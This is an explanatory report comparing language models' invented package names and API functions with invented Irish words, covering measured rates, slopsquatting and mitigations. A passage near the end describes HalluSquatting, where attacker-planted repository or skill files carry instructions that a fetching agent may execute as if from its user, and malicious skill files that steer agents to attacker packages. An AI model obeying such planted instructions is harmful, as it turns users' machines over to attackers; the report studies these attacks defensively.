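# Nonexistent functions in code and nonexistent words in human languages: how far language models make the same mistake in both

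## What it means for a name, a word or a rule not to exist

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and the same model can write English, Irish or Python code. Models that write code sometimes call functions or import packages that nobody ever wrote, and models that write human languages sometimes use words that no speaker uses and no dictionary lists. Researchers call both "hallucination", a loose term for fluent output with no basis in fact or in the user's request. The two failures look alike because in each the model produces a string that looks like a real name or word but isn't one. It is less clear how far they are the same mistake, partly because a language such as Irish, unlike a Python library, has no definite list of contents.

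### Writing one token at a time

Mueller (2026), in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*, defines language models as systems that assign probabilities to sequences of tokens. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a fragment of a word. Generation is a loop. The model takes the text so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software around it picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step:

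P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Unless a developer adds a check, no step in this loop compares the finished word or name with a list of those that exist. If each fragment is likely to follow the ones before it, the model outputs the complete name, whether or not anyone has defined it.

Earlier translation systems could not make this mistake because they chose whole words from a fixed list, typically of 30,000 to 50,000, and could write other words only by copying from the source text or looking a word up in a dictionary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) removed this limit by adapting byte pair encoding, a compression method. The method starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into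 a new symbol, and repeats. The paper's example dictionary contains *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. After four merges, the symbols include *low* and a word-final *er*, which together spell *lower*, a word not in the dictionary. On German text, the method replaced 1.75 million distinct words with about 63,000 symbols, which could spell every word in a separate test set.

Splitting words into subword units was meant to let translation systems produce words absent from their training text, and it mostly helped. Of 100 rare German words that Sennrich and colleagues examined, 56 were compounds, which a translator can often build from known parts. But a system that can build *Sonnensystem* ("solar system") from its parts can also build words that German does not have. Given *asinine situation*, one of their systems wrote *Asinin-Situation* where the reference translation had *dumme Situation*.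 Sennrich and colleagues judged the output wrong, though plausible as a loanword. When their best subword system for German wrote a word absent from its training text, that word matched the reference only 38.6% of the time. Many of the misses may have been valid German, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system invented words.

Models of code need this ability even more than translation models do. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues, 2020) counted more than 11 million distinct words in 13,362 Java projects. Over 40% of the vocabulary in the test projects did not occur in the training projects, because programmers can name things as they please. A model with a fixed word list would fail on those words. A subword model can assemble unseen names from smaller units, as *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code* (2019) had already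 described.

Most of those new names are harmless. The line `total_rainfall = 40`, for example, creates the name `total_rainfall`, which exists from then on in the program. A new name is a problem when it has to refer to something that somebody else has already defined.

### Terms from programming and from linguistics

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Library | a body of code for other programs to use | NumPy, for numerical work in Python |
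| Package | a bundle of reusable code that a programmer installs by name | `pip install numpy` installs NumPy |
| Registry | the public list from which programmers install packages | PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript |
| Function | a named piece of code that does a job when a program calls it | `round(2.718)` gives 3 |
| Parameter | a named slot for a value that a function takes | `ndigits` in `round(2.718, ndigits=2)` |
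| API | the functions, parameters and types that a library offers to other programs | NumPy's API includes `mean` and `sqrt` |
| Syntax | the rules for arranging symbols into a valid program | Python requires a colon after `while True` |
| Root | the part of a word that carries its main meaning | *walk* in *walked* |
| Ending | a piece that follows the root | *-ed* in *walked* |
| Inflection | a change of form that marks tense, number and the like | *walk*, *walks*, *walked* |
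| Word formation | the making of a new word from existing pieces | *sweet* and *-ish* give *sweetish* |

Roots and endings are both morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning or grammatical function. Tokens do not always match morphemes, so a model may split a word in the middle of its root.

The code examples repeatedly use what Runestone Academy's *Glossary* calls dot notation. To call a function from another module (a file or library of code), a Python programmer writes the module's name, a dot and the function's name. For example, `np.mean(x)` calls the function `mean` in NumPy, which is customarily shortened to `np`.

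### Rules and inventories

Programming languages and human languages each have a stock of items and a set of rules for combining them. The syntax of a programming language corresponds to the grammar of a human language. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) compares a syntax error to a grammatical error, since both break the internal constraints of a language. The names in an API correspond to vocabulary.

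The two sides differ greatly in size. Miranda-Pena and colleagues needed about four hours to convert Python's formal grammar by hand into a format that software can check. For library contents they wrote a program to extract function names and parameters from each library's documentation, and one of their three test sets alone draws on 139 libraries. Frequency differs too. Almost every Python file that contains a loop follows the colon rule, so a model meets the rule constantly in training. Names are another matter: in the Java collection of Karampatsis and colleagues, 83% of the distinct words occurred ten times or fewer, and a quarter occurred once. (Those counts include names that programmers made up for their own use, so they overstate the size of the APIs proper.)

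If the pairing is good, models should seldom break the rules of a well-documented language and should more often get its names or words wrong. The pairing is rough, though, and it fits inflection and word formation poorly because these are rules that produce words. A model that knows the Irish past-tense endings can apply them to a root that has no verb, and the result will follow the grammar but won't exist in the vocabulary.

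A rule can also be nonexistent. In C and Java, `x++` adds one to a number, so a model that writes it in Python for this purpose is using a rule that Python lacks. A model would make a similar mistake in a human language if it labeled an English noun as ablative, a case that exists in Latin but not in English.

### One line of code and one Irish verb

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives `np.linear_regression(X, y)` as an example of a call to a library function that does not exist. Linear regression fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data, and a numerical library might well offer it.

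Python handles the line in two stages. First the parser, the component that checks syntax, reads a name, a dot, another name, and two values in brackets with a comma between them. This is valid syntax, so the program starts. Python looks up `np.linear_regression` only when execution reaches the line, and then halts with an error because NumPy contains nothing called `linear_regression`. By contrast, the Python tutorial's example of a syntax error, `while True print('Hello world')`, is missing a colon, so the parser stops before anything runs.

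Each part of the name follows common usage. `np` is the usual short form for NumPy, "linear regression" is the standard term, and joining words with an underscore is normal Python style. Another library, scikit-learn, has a real tool with nearly the same name, *sklearn.linear_model.LinearRegression*. If NumPy's developers added the function, the line could run unchanged. Miranda-Pena and colleagues define a hallucination in code by this property, as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed".

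Linguists studying Irish describe invented verbs in almost the same way. For *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT translate English texts into Irish. To translate "we sequenced", GPT-4 treated the noun *sraith* ("series") as a verb and wrote *shraitheamar*. The ending is correct for "we" in the past tense, and the *h* marks a softening of the first consonant that the Irish past tense requires. They write that such forms would be morphologically well-formed "if they were actual Irish verbs".

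An invented item is a name, word, character or rule that a model uses as if it existed in a language or library, though it does not. An item can be well-formed (built according to the rules) without being attested (found in actual use, in a dictionary or in a large body of text). *Shraitheamar* is well-formed but, in the judgement of Castilho and colleagues, unattested. Another of GPT-4's inventions, *athsraitheadh*, is neither, because the prefix *ath-* ("re-") should have softened the consonant after it and did not. Castilho and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for invented words that do follow the rules. The definition for code requires only valid syntax, so it includes a call to `np.qqzx(X, y)`, which would work if the function existed, though no programmer would take it for a real one.

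### Near neighbours of an invented item

Models make many other errors, and studies do not always separate them from the use of nonexistent names, words or rules. For example, a false statement can consist entirely of real words. If a model wrote that Irish *sraith* means "river", it would be giving the wrong meaning for a word that exists.

Misspelling is harder to distinguish from invention. Someone who types `np.aray` means the real function `np.array` and has left out a letter. A model has no intention to consult, so the researcher has to infer the target from the output, and some cases are ambiguous. GPT-4 translated "chew" into Irish as *chog*, apparently by cutting *chogain* short and conjugating the rest. Castilho and colleagues counted it as an invention, but one could as easily call it a botched form of a real word.

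A model can also misuse something that exists. Gao and colleagues list `async for line in file`, a construction that Python has but that does not work on an ordinary file. They sensibly place it in a different class from `np.linear_regression`, but they call the NumPy class "library misuse", although that function does not exist.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues use a broader definition than the one above. Their "imaginary features" include missing libraries, functions and parameters, and also values of the wrong type. In one of their examples, the code passes a list of pairs to the NumPy function `random.choice`, which requires a one-dimensional list. The function and its parameter `a` both exist, so this is not an invention under the definition above. The rates they report for imaginary features therefore include some misuses of real functions as well as inventions.

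Existence can also depend on the version. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has the function `torch.compile()` in version 2.0 but not in earlier versions, so the same line can work on one computer and cause an error on another. Gao and colleagues treat this as a conflict with the environment, which seems right because the model has named a real function that the user's version lacks.

### Inventing a name and accepting one

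*Importing Phantoms* (2025) describes a scenario in which a user asks how to protect passwords in Python and the model recommends `securehashlib`, a package that does not exist. The danger is that an attacker could register the name and put harmful code behind it. In this scenario, the model supplied the name. If the user had instead misremembered or invented the name and asked how to install the package, and the model had explained how, the output might be identical. But the model would have failed at a different task, which is recognising that a name in the user's question refers to nothing.

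Jung and Gonen (2026) measured the second failure on a large scale in *PhantomBench*. They built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For instance, they combined *enteric* and *macromolecule* into *entermolecule*, then replaced *nuclear* in *nuclear chemistry* with it to make *entermolecule chemistry*. They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of text. The lack of a match is strong evidence that a term doesn't exist, but not proof. As they acknowledge, people coin words freely, the collection may miss some that are in use, and it stops in 2023.

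They then asked about each item with some questions that left its existence open ("Does the term 'X' actually exist?") and others that assumed it ("What does 'X' mean?"). A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained from answering, and any that did not counted as a failure. A response could therefore pass while still treating the item as real, for instance by stating that it has no particular date. Across six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), the failure rate was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. On a subset of about a thousand technical terms, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger commercial model from 2025, were 2.8% for existence and 35% for meaning.

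The wording of the question clearly matters, but presupposition cannot be the whole explanation. On the same technical terms, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 14.3% of questions about whether a term existed but on under 1% of questions about when it originated, even though the latter presuppose that the term exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about a date leaves less room for a plausible answer than one about meaning. The scoring may also lower the failure rate for date questions, since a model can decline to give a date without doubting that the term exists. On made-up names of events, places and works, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about equally often on questions about existence (29.3%) and meaning (28.6%).

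A comparison between code and human language therefore cannot use the rate at which models accept invented terms to measure how often they invent them. The Irish translations come much closer to unprompted invention, because the source texts were ordinary English and the models produced the Irish forms. But the prompts still applied some pressure. When a translation left a word in English, Castilho and colleagues told the model to translate the text again and make sure to translate that word, which implies that Irish has a word for it.

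## Invented package names: how often they appear and how attackers use them

Package names are the easiest inventions to count because a researcher can look up each one in a public registry, without asking a native speaker to judge it. But anyone can also add packages to a registry, so an attacker could register an invented name such as `securehashlib`.

### The measurements of 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. Half of the prompts were real questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. For the other half,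 the researchers had another model turn descriptions of the most popular packages on PyPI and npm into coding requests. Fourteen of the 16 models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and two wrote only Python, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

It is hard to tell from code which packages it needs, because a module and the package that contains it can have different names. For example, `import cv2` loads a module from the package `opencv-python`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They took names from the install commands that models wrote without being asked, which appeared in about 7% of the output. They gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code required. They also asked the model which packages would be useful for the original task. They counted any name missing from copies of the PyPI and npm lists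 of 10 January 2024 as an invention. An invented name that an attacker had already registered counted as real, so they describe their rates as lower bounds.

The models named 2.23 million packages, counting repeats, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 distinct names. The rate of invented names averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. In Python, it ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for CodeLlama 7B, and in JavaScript from 4.00% to 35.71% for the same two models. These models are now several generations old, so the 2024 figures are not a guide to current systems.

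Like the Irish translation prompts, some of these prompts pressed the model for an answer. When the researchers asked which packages would be useful for a task, they told the model to begin its response with a package name, so it could not properly reply that the task needed none. The install commands are a better sample of unprompted invention, although a small one. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, 1,381 of 76,313 names came from install commands, and 3.77% of those were invented, about the same as its overall rate. But 12 of the 13 open models had a lower rate in their Python install commands than overall. DeepSeek 33B's rate was 8.80% in install commands and 16.53% overall. The open models' average of 21.7% therefore probably overstates how often they gave users unprompted instructions to install nonexistent packages, at least in Python.

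### Which names came back, and what they looked like

An attacker gains little from a name that a model invents only once. To measure how often invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. They ran this test and most of their other detailed tests on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. Of the invented names, 58% reappeared more than once, including 43% that reappeared all ten times, while 39% never reappeared.

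Some of this repetition may be due to the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the model almost always produces its most probable token. In the main experiment, the researchers had models write code at a temperature of 0.7 but answer the questions about packages at 0.01. If they kept those settings here, a model asked the same question about the same task would have given nearly the same list every time. Even so, the result means that an invented name was often the model's most probable answer rather than a chance result.

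The researchers also tried discarding improbable tokens before each draw. They expected this to reduce invented names, but the rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. Raising the temperature had a larger effect. For OpenAI's models, the rate increased a little between 0 and 1 and then steeply up to the maximum of 2, where it reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. The open models accept temperatures up to 5, and at the highest settings they named more invented packages than real ones. A low temperature helps, but it can't prevent an invented name that the model already ranks first.

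Few of the names were misspellings. The researchers measured edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4% were one or two edits from the nearest real package, 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more. Some of the names (8.7%) belonged to real npm packages, which a Python programmer cannot install from PyPI. Only 133 belonged to packages that had been deleted from PyPI.

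Most distinct invented names (81%) appeared in only one model's output, even though several of the 16 models belonged to the same families. Models that recommended a wider range of packages also invented more of them. All 16 had higher rates of invented names, by about 10% on average, on questions and packages that had become popular in the past year, probably because the models' training text contained little about these newer topics.

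The researchers mixed real and invented names and asked the models whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek answered correctly more than 75% of the time for names they had invented themselves, while CodeLlama classified most names as valid. A model can therefore invent a package name in one answer and correctly reply in the next that no such package exists. Similarly, Jung and Gonen found that models treated made-up terms as real more often when the question assumed they were.

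### Remedies in 2024 and their cost

Spracklen and colleagues then tried three ways of lowering the rate of invented names on two open models. The first was retrieval. They built a database of 65,000 statements about what the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could do, found the five that most closely matched each question, and added them to the prompt. The second was self-checking, in which the model classified each name it had produced as valid or invalid and generated again, up to five times, if a name was invalid. The third was fine-tuning, in which they trained the models further on 560,000 earlier answers after removing every invented package name.

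| Method | Invented names, DeepSeek 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, probably because the model classifies most names as valid. Fine-tuning worked best by far, but it made the models worse at writing code. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the share that DeepSeek solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The researchers tested for this decline only with fine-tuning. Retrieval and self-checking leave the model unchanged, but they could still affect the code it writes.

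### Rates in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (April 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The rate of invented names ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%, and all five models invented the same 104 names. These figures come from a November 2026 revision. Articles often quote the first versions of the paper, which reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names.

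The first versions compared names with package lists from 2025, which lacked some packages that existed by the time of the test. They also counted some correct code as wrong. If a model wrote `import cv2`, for instance, a search for a package called `cv2` could make a correct line look like an invention. For the new version, Churilov checked each live registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions, including 189 that were import names of real packages.

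| Model | Invented names, Python | Invented names, JavaScript | Invented names, both | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

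Churilov concludes that these models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models did in 2024, and that open models have caught up. Both comparisons are loose. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models for lists of packages, whereas Churilov took names from the install commands and import statements in the models' answers. The 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, was also a rate for Python alone. All five newer models had higher rates than that in Python, but lower rates than GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00% in JavaScript. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study, so its result doesn't show that small open models have improved.

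The new rates may also be too low or too high. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. Churilov's table covers only about 1,157 common import names, so a few correct imports probably still count as inventions, which would raise them. Two of the five models Churilov calls "frontier" are their makers' smaller versions, and none of the five came out after March 2026.

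The shared names are the more worrying result. Each of the five models invented the same 104 names, out of 2,282 distinct names in the new count. In 2024, most invented names were peculiar to one model, so it seemed that an attacker would have to study each model separately. A shared name could reach the users of four companies at once. About half of the 104 (54 names) are a single edit away from a registered package, although registries are now so full that a near match is less significant than it sounds. Four more are parts of Ember, a JavaScript framework. Programmers can import them but cannot install them separately, and only Ember's developers could register them.

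Small models probably still invent more names. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a system built mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a model people can run on their own computers. About 11% of the package names their software extracted were missing from PyPI. But they had written 105 of their 300 prompts to provoke mistakes, in some cases by naming a package themselves, so the figure isn't comparable with Churilov's. On 20 routine data-engineering tasks, the system's final output never included a suspect name. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends the measurements beyond Python and JavaScript to Rust, whose programmers call packages "crates".

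### Agents that can look names up

Churilov left out agents, which are programs that let a model run commands and search the web. An agent can look up a name before using it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using repositories instead of packages. A repository is a project's collection of files on a site such as GitHub, and its address includes the owner's name. The researchers gave the model only the project's name, so it had to find or guess the owner.

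They first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without any tools. The models got 92.4% of the addresses wrong for ten popular projects from 2025, and 0.9% wrong for five famous projects from 2018 or earlier. The older projects had almost certainly appeared in the training text, and most of the newer ones had not. Many of the wrong addresses combined the project's name with a real but unrelated account, rather than an invented one.

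The researchers then ran Cursor CLI, a coding agent, with three different models on five recent projects. When the agent searched the web first, 877 of 939 addresses (93.4%) were correct, compared with 4 of 442 (0.9%) when it did not. The model decided whether to search, so the groups were not randomly assigned, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The agent skipped the search in about a third of the runs, depending on the model and on small changes in wording. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, almost always searched when the user wrote "clone" and the project's name, but almost never when the user asked it to print the command for doing so. For one project whose name resembled others, Gemini searched every time and still gave the wrong address in 55% of runs.

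Looking up a package should be easier, since its name is enough to find it, but these results do not measure that. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) examined the August 2026 logs of the coding agents on one computer. The agents had proposed 121 install commands containing 34 distinct package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it belonged to a tool that Schipper had written and never published. One developer's logs can't establish a rate, but they suggest that an agent doing ordinary work with well-known packages may seldom invent a package name.

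### The history of `react-codeshift`

Some invented names spread beyond the conversation in which they arose. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces one, `react-codeshift`, from its probable origin to the projects that copied it. The name joins the start of `react-codemod` to the end of `jscodeshift`, both real tools. `jscodeshift`, from Facebook, makes automatic changes across a body of JavaScript code, and `react-codemod` is a collection of such changes for React, a library for building web pages. The invented name is five edits from `react-codemod` and six from `jscodeshift`, so a name can be many edits from real names and still be related to them.

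The earliest occurrence Eriksen found dates from 17 October 2025, when somebody added 47 "skills" to a public repository. Skills are text files with instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. A language model had written these, apparently without human review, and at least two contained instructions to download and run `react-codeshift`. Eriksen did not see the model produce the name, so its origin is an inference. People also publish instructions for packages that don't exist. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes how the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, had instructions to run `mikro-orm-esm`, which was not on npm. But a model is the likely source of `react-codeshift`, because the files were machine-written and the name blends two related names.

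Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 to keep it from attackers. By then, 237 repositories referred to it, according to Eriksen's account. All 237 go back to the same source, so the figure counts copies of one invention, not separate inventions by models. Most are forks, which are copies of an entire repository. About 100 forks kept the file in its original location, and one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories. None of the 237 was a major project.

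*幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"; 張, 2026) wrongly reports that 237 repositories downloaded the package. It also divides invented names into 38% blends, 13% misspellings and 51% pure fabrications, which add up to 102%. Spracklen and colleagues found that 38% of invented names were three to five edits from a real package name and 13% were one or two edits away, but edit distance does not show that a name is a blend. The remaining share in their study was 48.6%, not 51%. Eriksen recorded about 74 downloads of the package on the first day, which is normal because automatic scanners download every new package. After that there were between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the copied instructions, which is plausible, although a download count does not identify who is downloading. The package was empty and harmed nobody.

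### Slopsquatting and HalluSquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that people or agents install the attacker's code. The term combines "slop" (low-quality AI output) with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled names. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the victim's computer, and registration is free.

By uploading harmless packages under invented names, researchers have shown that people will install them. Models often recommended installing `huggingface-cli` to get a real tool that has a different install command. The security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. According to Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, the package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the mistaken command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

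Churilov's paper offers the best evidence on how often strangers register such names. On 30 April 2026 Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed public for six months. By 7 November somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. The published names were registered no more often than the rest, but the groups were so small that only a large effect would have been detectable. One of the 25 had contained malware (harmful software), which npm removed. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration isn't necessarily an attack.

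Models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that had contained malware. Churilov relied for these on OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. Some of the malicious packages listed there come from researchers seeking rewards rather than from criminals. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks harmful packages, estimates that such researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of those added between October 2024 and January 2025.

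Larger campaigns are certainly malicious, but their link to language models is uncertain. In August 2026 one attacker flooded npm with packages that installed spyware on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. OpenSourceMalware's headline, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, calls this slopsquatting, but the article, which counts 788 packages, says only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the same hedge. OpenSourceMalware does not show that a model ever suggested any of the names. Red Hot Cyber makes a firmer claim about PhantomRaven, a campaign that steals developers' access keys. It reports that the operators track the names that models invent and register them, and that developers then install the malware. If that is right, invented names have caused real harm, but the report is second-hand.

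In July 2026, Spira and colleagues extended the idea from packages to repositories and agent skills, and named the attack HalluSquatting. It differs in that the attacker's files can contain instructions for the agent as well as harmful code. An agent that fetches these files may carry out the instructions as if its user had given them. In controlled trials, the full attack worked 20% to 65% of the time on six coding assistants and 40% to 100% of the time on three personal assistants. The researchers planted the files themselves and warned the affected companies before publication.

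These trials demonstrate a danger but do not document any victims. Spira and colleagues showed that an attacker's code could run on a user's machine, which is the step that a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) would need. They did not build a botnet, although the headline of Kovacs (2026), *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, could give the impression that one exists. Attackers may not have to wait for a model to make a mistake, since *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) reports that a malicious skill file can steer an agent towards a package of the attacker's choice.

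### Why it is not enough that a name exists

The usual advice, to check that a package exists before installing it, catches broken code early but gives little protection against an attack. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails harmlessly. The attack works only after the attacker has registered the name, and by then the package passes the check. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) calls a registry lookup "structurally blind" in this situation. A lookup would still help an agent that writes a package name into a file for later use, because it can catch a nonexistent package that somebody might register before the file is used.

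A model can also name a real, harmless package that is the wrong one for the task. A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python needs `tabula-py`. The command `pip install tabula` also installs a package, but when Schipper checked on 2 September 2026, it was an unrelated program for laying out tables in plain text, last updated in November 2012. The names are easy to confuse because the correct line for loading `tabula-py` is `import tabula`, so a model can write correct code and then give the wrong install command. Because the `tabula` package exists, it is not an invented item under the definition used here. The error is more like using a real word with the wrong meaning, such as the Irish word *sraith* ("series") to mean "river".

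Raj and Sahu, who supplied the `tabula` example, built a detector for such cases. It looks up each name on PyPI and, if the package exists, uses the name and the public record to estimate whether it is suspicious. The estimate depends mostly on how many people maintain the package and whether its page links to GitHub. Half of the detector's 179 flags were for packages already on PyPI, which Raj and Sahu describe as squats or low-quality lookalikes.

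That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They did not inspect the packages for harmful code, and a neglected package can have one maintainer and no link without being malicious. The detector also reads import statements. Of its 90 flags on existing packages, 36 were for `pil`, but `import PIL` is the correct way to load the image library Pillow, so many of those flags were probably false alarms. An attacker could also add a second maintainer and a link. The example still shows that a lookup cannot distinguish `tabula` from `tabula-py`.

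Lookups produce false alarms too. They reject the Ember modules, which are valid in code, and they rejected Schipper's private tool. They also accept ordinary words that happen to be registered, such as "installation", "both" and "binaries", which an early version of Schipper's script mistook for package names.

A person can do better by checking whether the package is the one the task needs. The description, publisher and last release date would have ruled out `tabula` in a minute. An organisation can keep a list of approved packages, which would block both the unrelated package and the attacker's. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists blunt, because someone has to keep them up to date. Registries can also refuse certain names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that, under its existing rules and list of prohibited names, only 41 of the Python names on the earlier shared list could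 be registered.

Other researchers want to stop the model from producing the names at all. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names while the model is generating them. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a later paper by Spracklen and others, trains invented names out of the model, using the registry to determine which names are real. If an attacker registered an invented name before the training, the training would treat it as real and protect the attacker's package. *LLM Ghostbusters* therefore uses a fixed copy of the PyPI list, which excludes any name registered after the copy was made. This also excludes new legitimate packages, and in 2024 all 16 models did worst on recent packages.

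## Functions, parameters and syntax that real libraries and languages lack

A model can choose a real and suitable package and still call a function that the package does not contain. Usually the program stops with an error. An attacker gains much less from this than from an invented package name, because outsiders cannot add functions to somebody else's library. Invented functions are a closer parallel to invented words than invented package names are, because a large library has thousands of functions with fairly regular names, and a model that has seen only some of them can guess at the rest.

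### Rare functions

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much a function's rarity affects whether models call it correctly in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, is a set of 622 short Python tasks, each of which needs one function from the libraries that control Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt imports the library, describes the task in a comment and stops just before the function's name. To estimate how often each function appeared in models' training data, the researchers counted its occurrences in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. Rare functions occur there at most 10 times and common ones more than 100 times. A call counted as valid if it named a function that did the task and gave it arguments that the function accepts.

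| Model | Valid calls, common functions | Valid calls, 11 to 100 occurrences | Valid calls, rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 87.80% | 52.67% | 12.36% |

General programming skill helped less than one might expect. GPT-4o solved 90% of the HumanEval problems and DeepSeekCoder 33B solved 52%, but their scores on rare functions differed by less than four points.

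Of GPT-4o's invalid calls for rare functions, 53% named a function that does not exist, 34% named the right function but with the wrong arguments, and 13% named a real function that does something else. GPT-4o therefore invented a function in about a third of its attempts to call rare functions.

The invented names often follow the wording of the task. Given the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", CodeGemma 7B wrote `client.get_latest_upgrade_details(...)` instead of the real function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Models can invent parameters in the same way, even for common functions. In a call to Amazon's `complete_lifecycle_action`, the model correctly used the parameter `LifecycleHookName` but then added a nonexistent `LifecycleHookToken`. The real parameter is `LifecycleActionToken`.

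Adding documentation to the prompt helped only when the model needed it. Jain and colleagues retrieved documentation with a search that found the right page half the time. GPT-4o's valid calls rose from 39% to 48% for rare functions but fell from 94% to 55% for common ones, because irrelevant pages caused errors. The researchers then added documentation only when the function in the model's first attempt was missing from the official list or when the model had given some token of the name a probability below 0.8. Valid calls for rare functions rose to 55%, and those for common functions stayed at 94%. The probability threshold is useful because the models tended to be less confident about calls they got wrong.

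### Old versions, similar functions and other languages

Some of the nonexistent functions that models write did exist in earlier versions of a library. In the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, programmers wrote `tf.Session()` to run a calculation, but version 2 removed that name. Miranda-Pena and colleagues list it among their imaginary features, although it is a real function that the installed version lacks. A model's training text mixes code for many versions of a library, and much of that code isn't marked with the version it needs.

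*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It recorded which functions and parameters PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy (a library for scientific calculation) had in each of 29 versions. Software could then sort wrong answers into three types: real names that were not the ones the task needed, names from another version, and names that had never appeared in any version. When the models had to choose a function, their most common error was choosing a real one that was wrong for the task. The other main error was inventing a name, which became rarer with each generation of GPT models. The models hardly ever chose a function from the wrong version.

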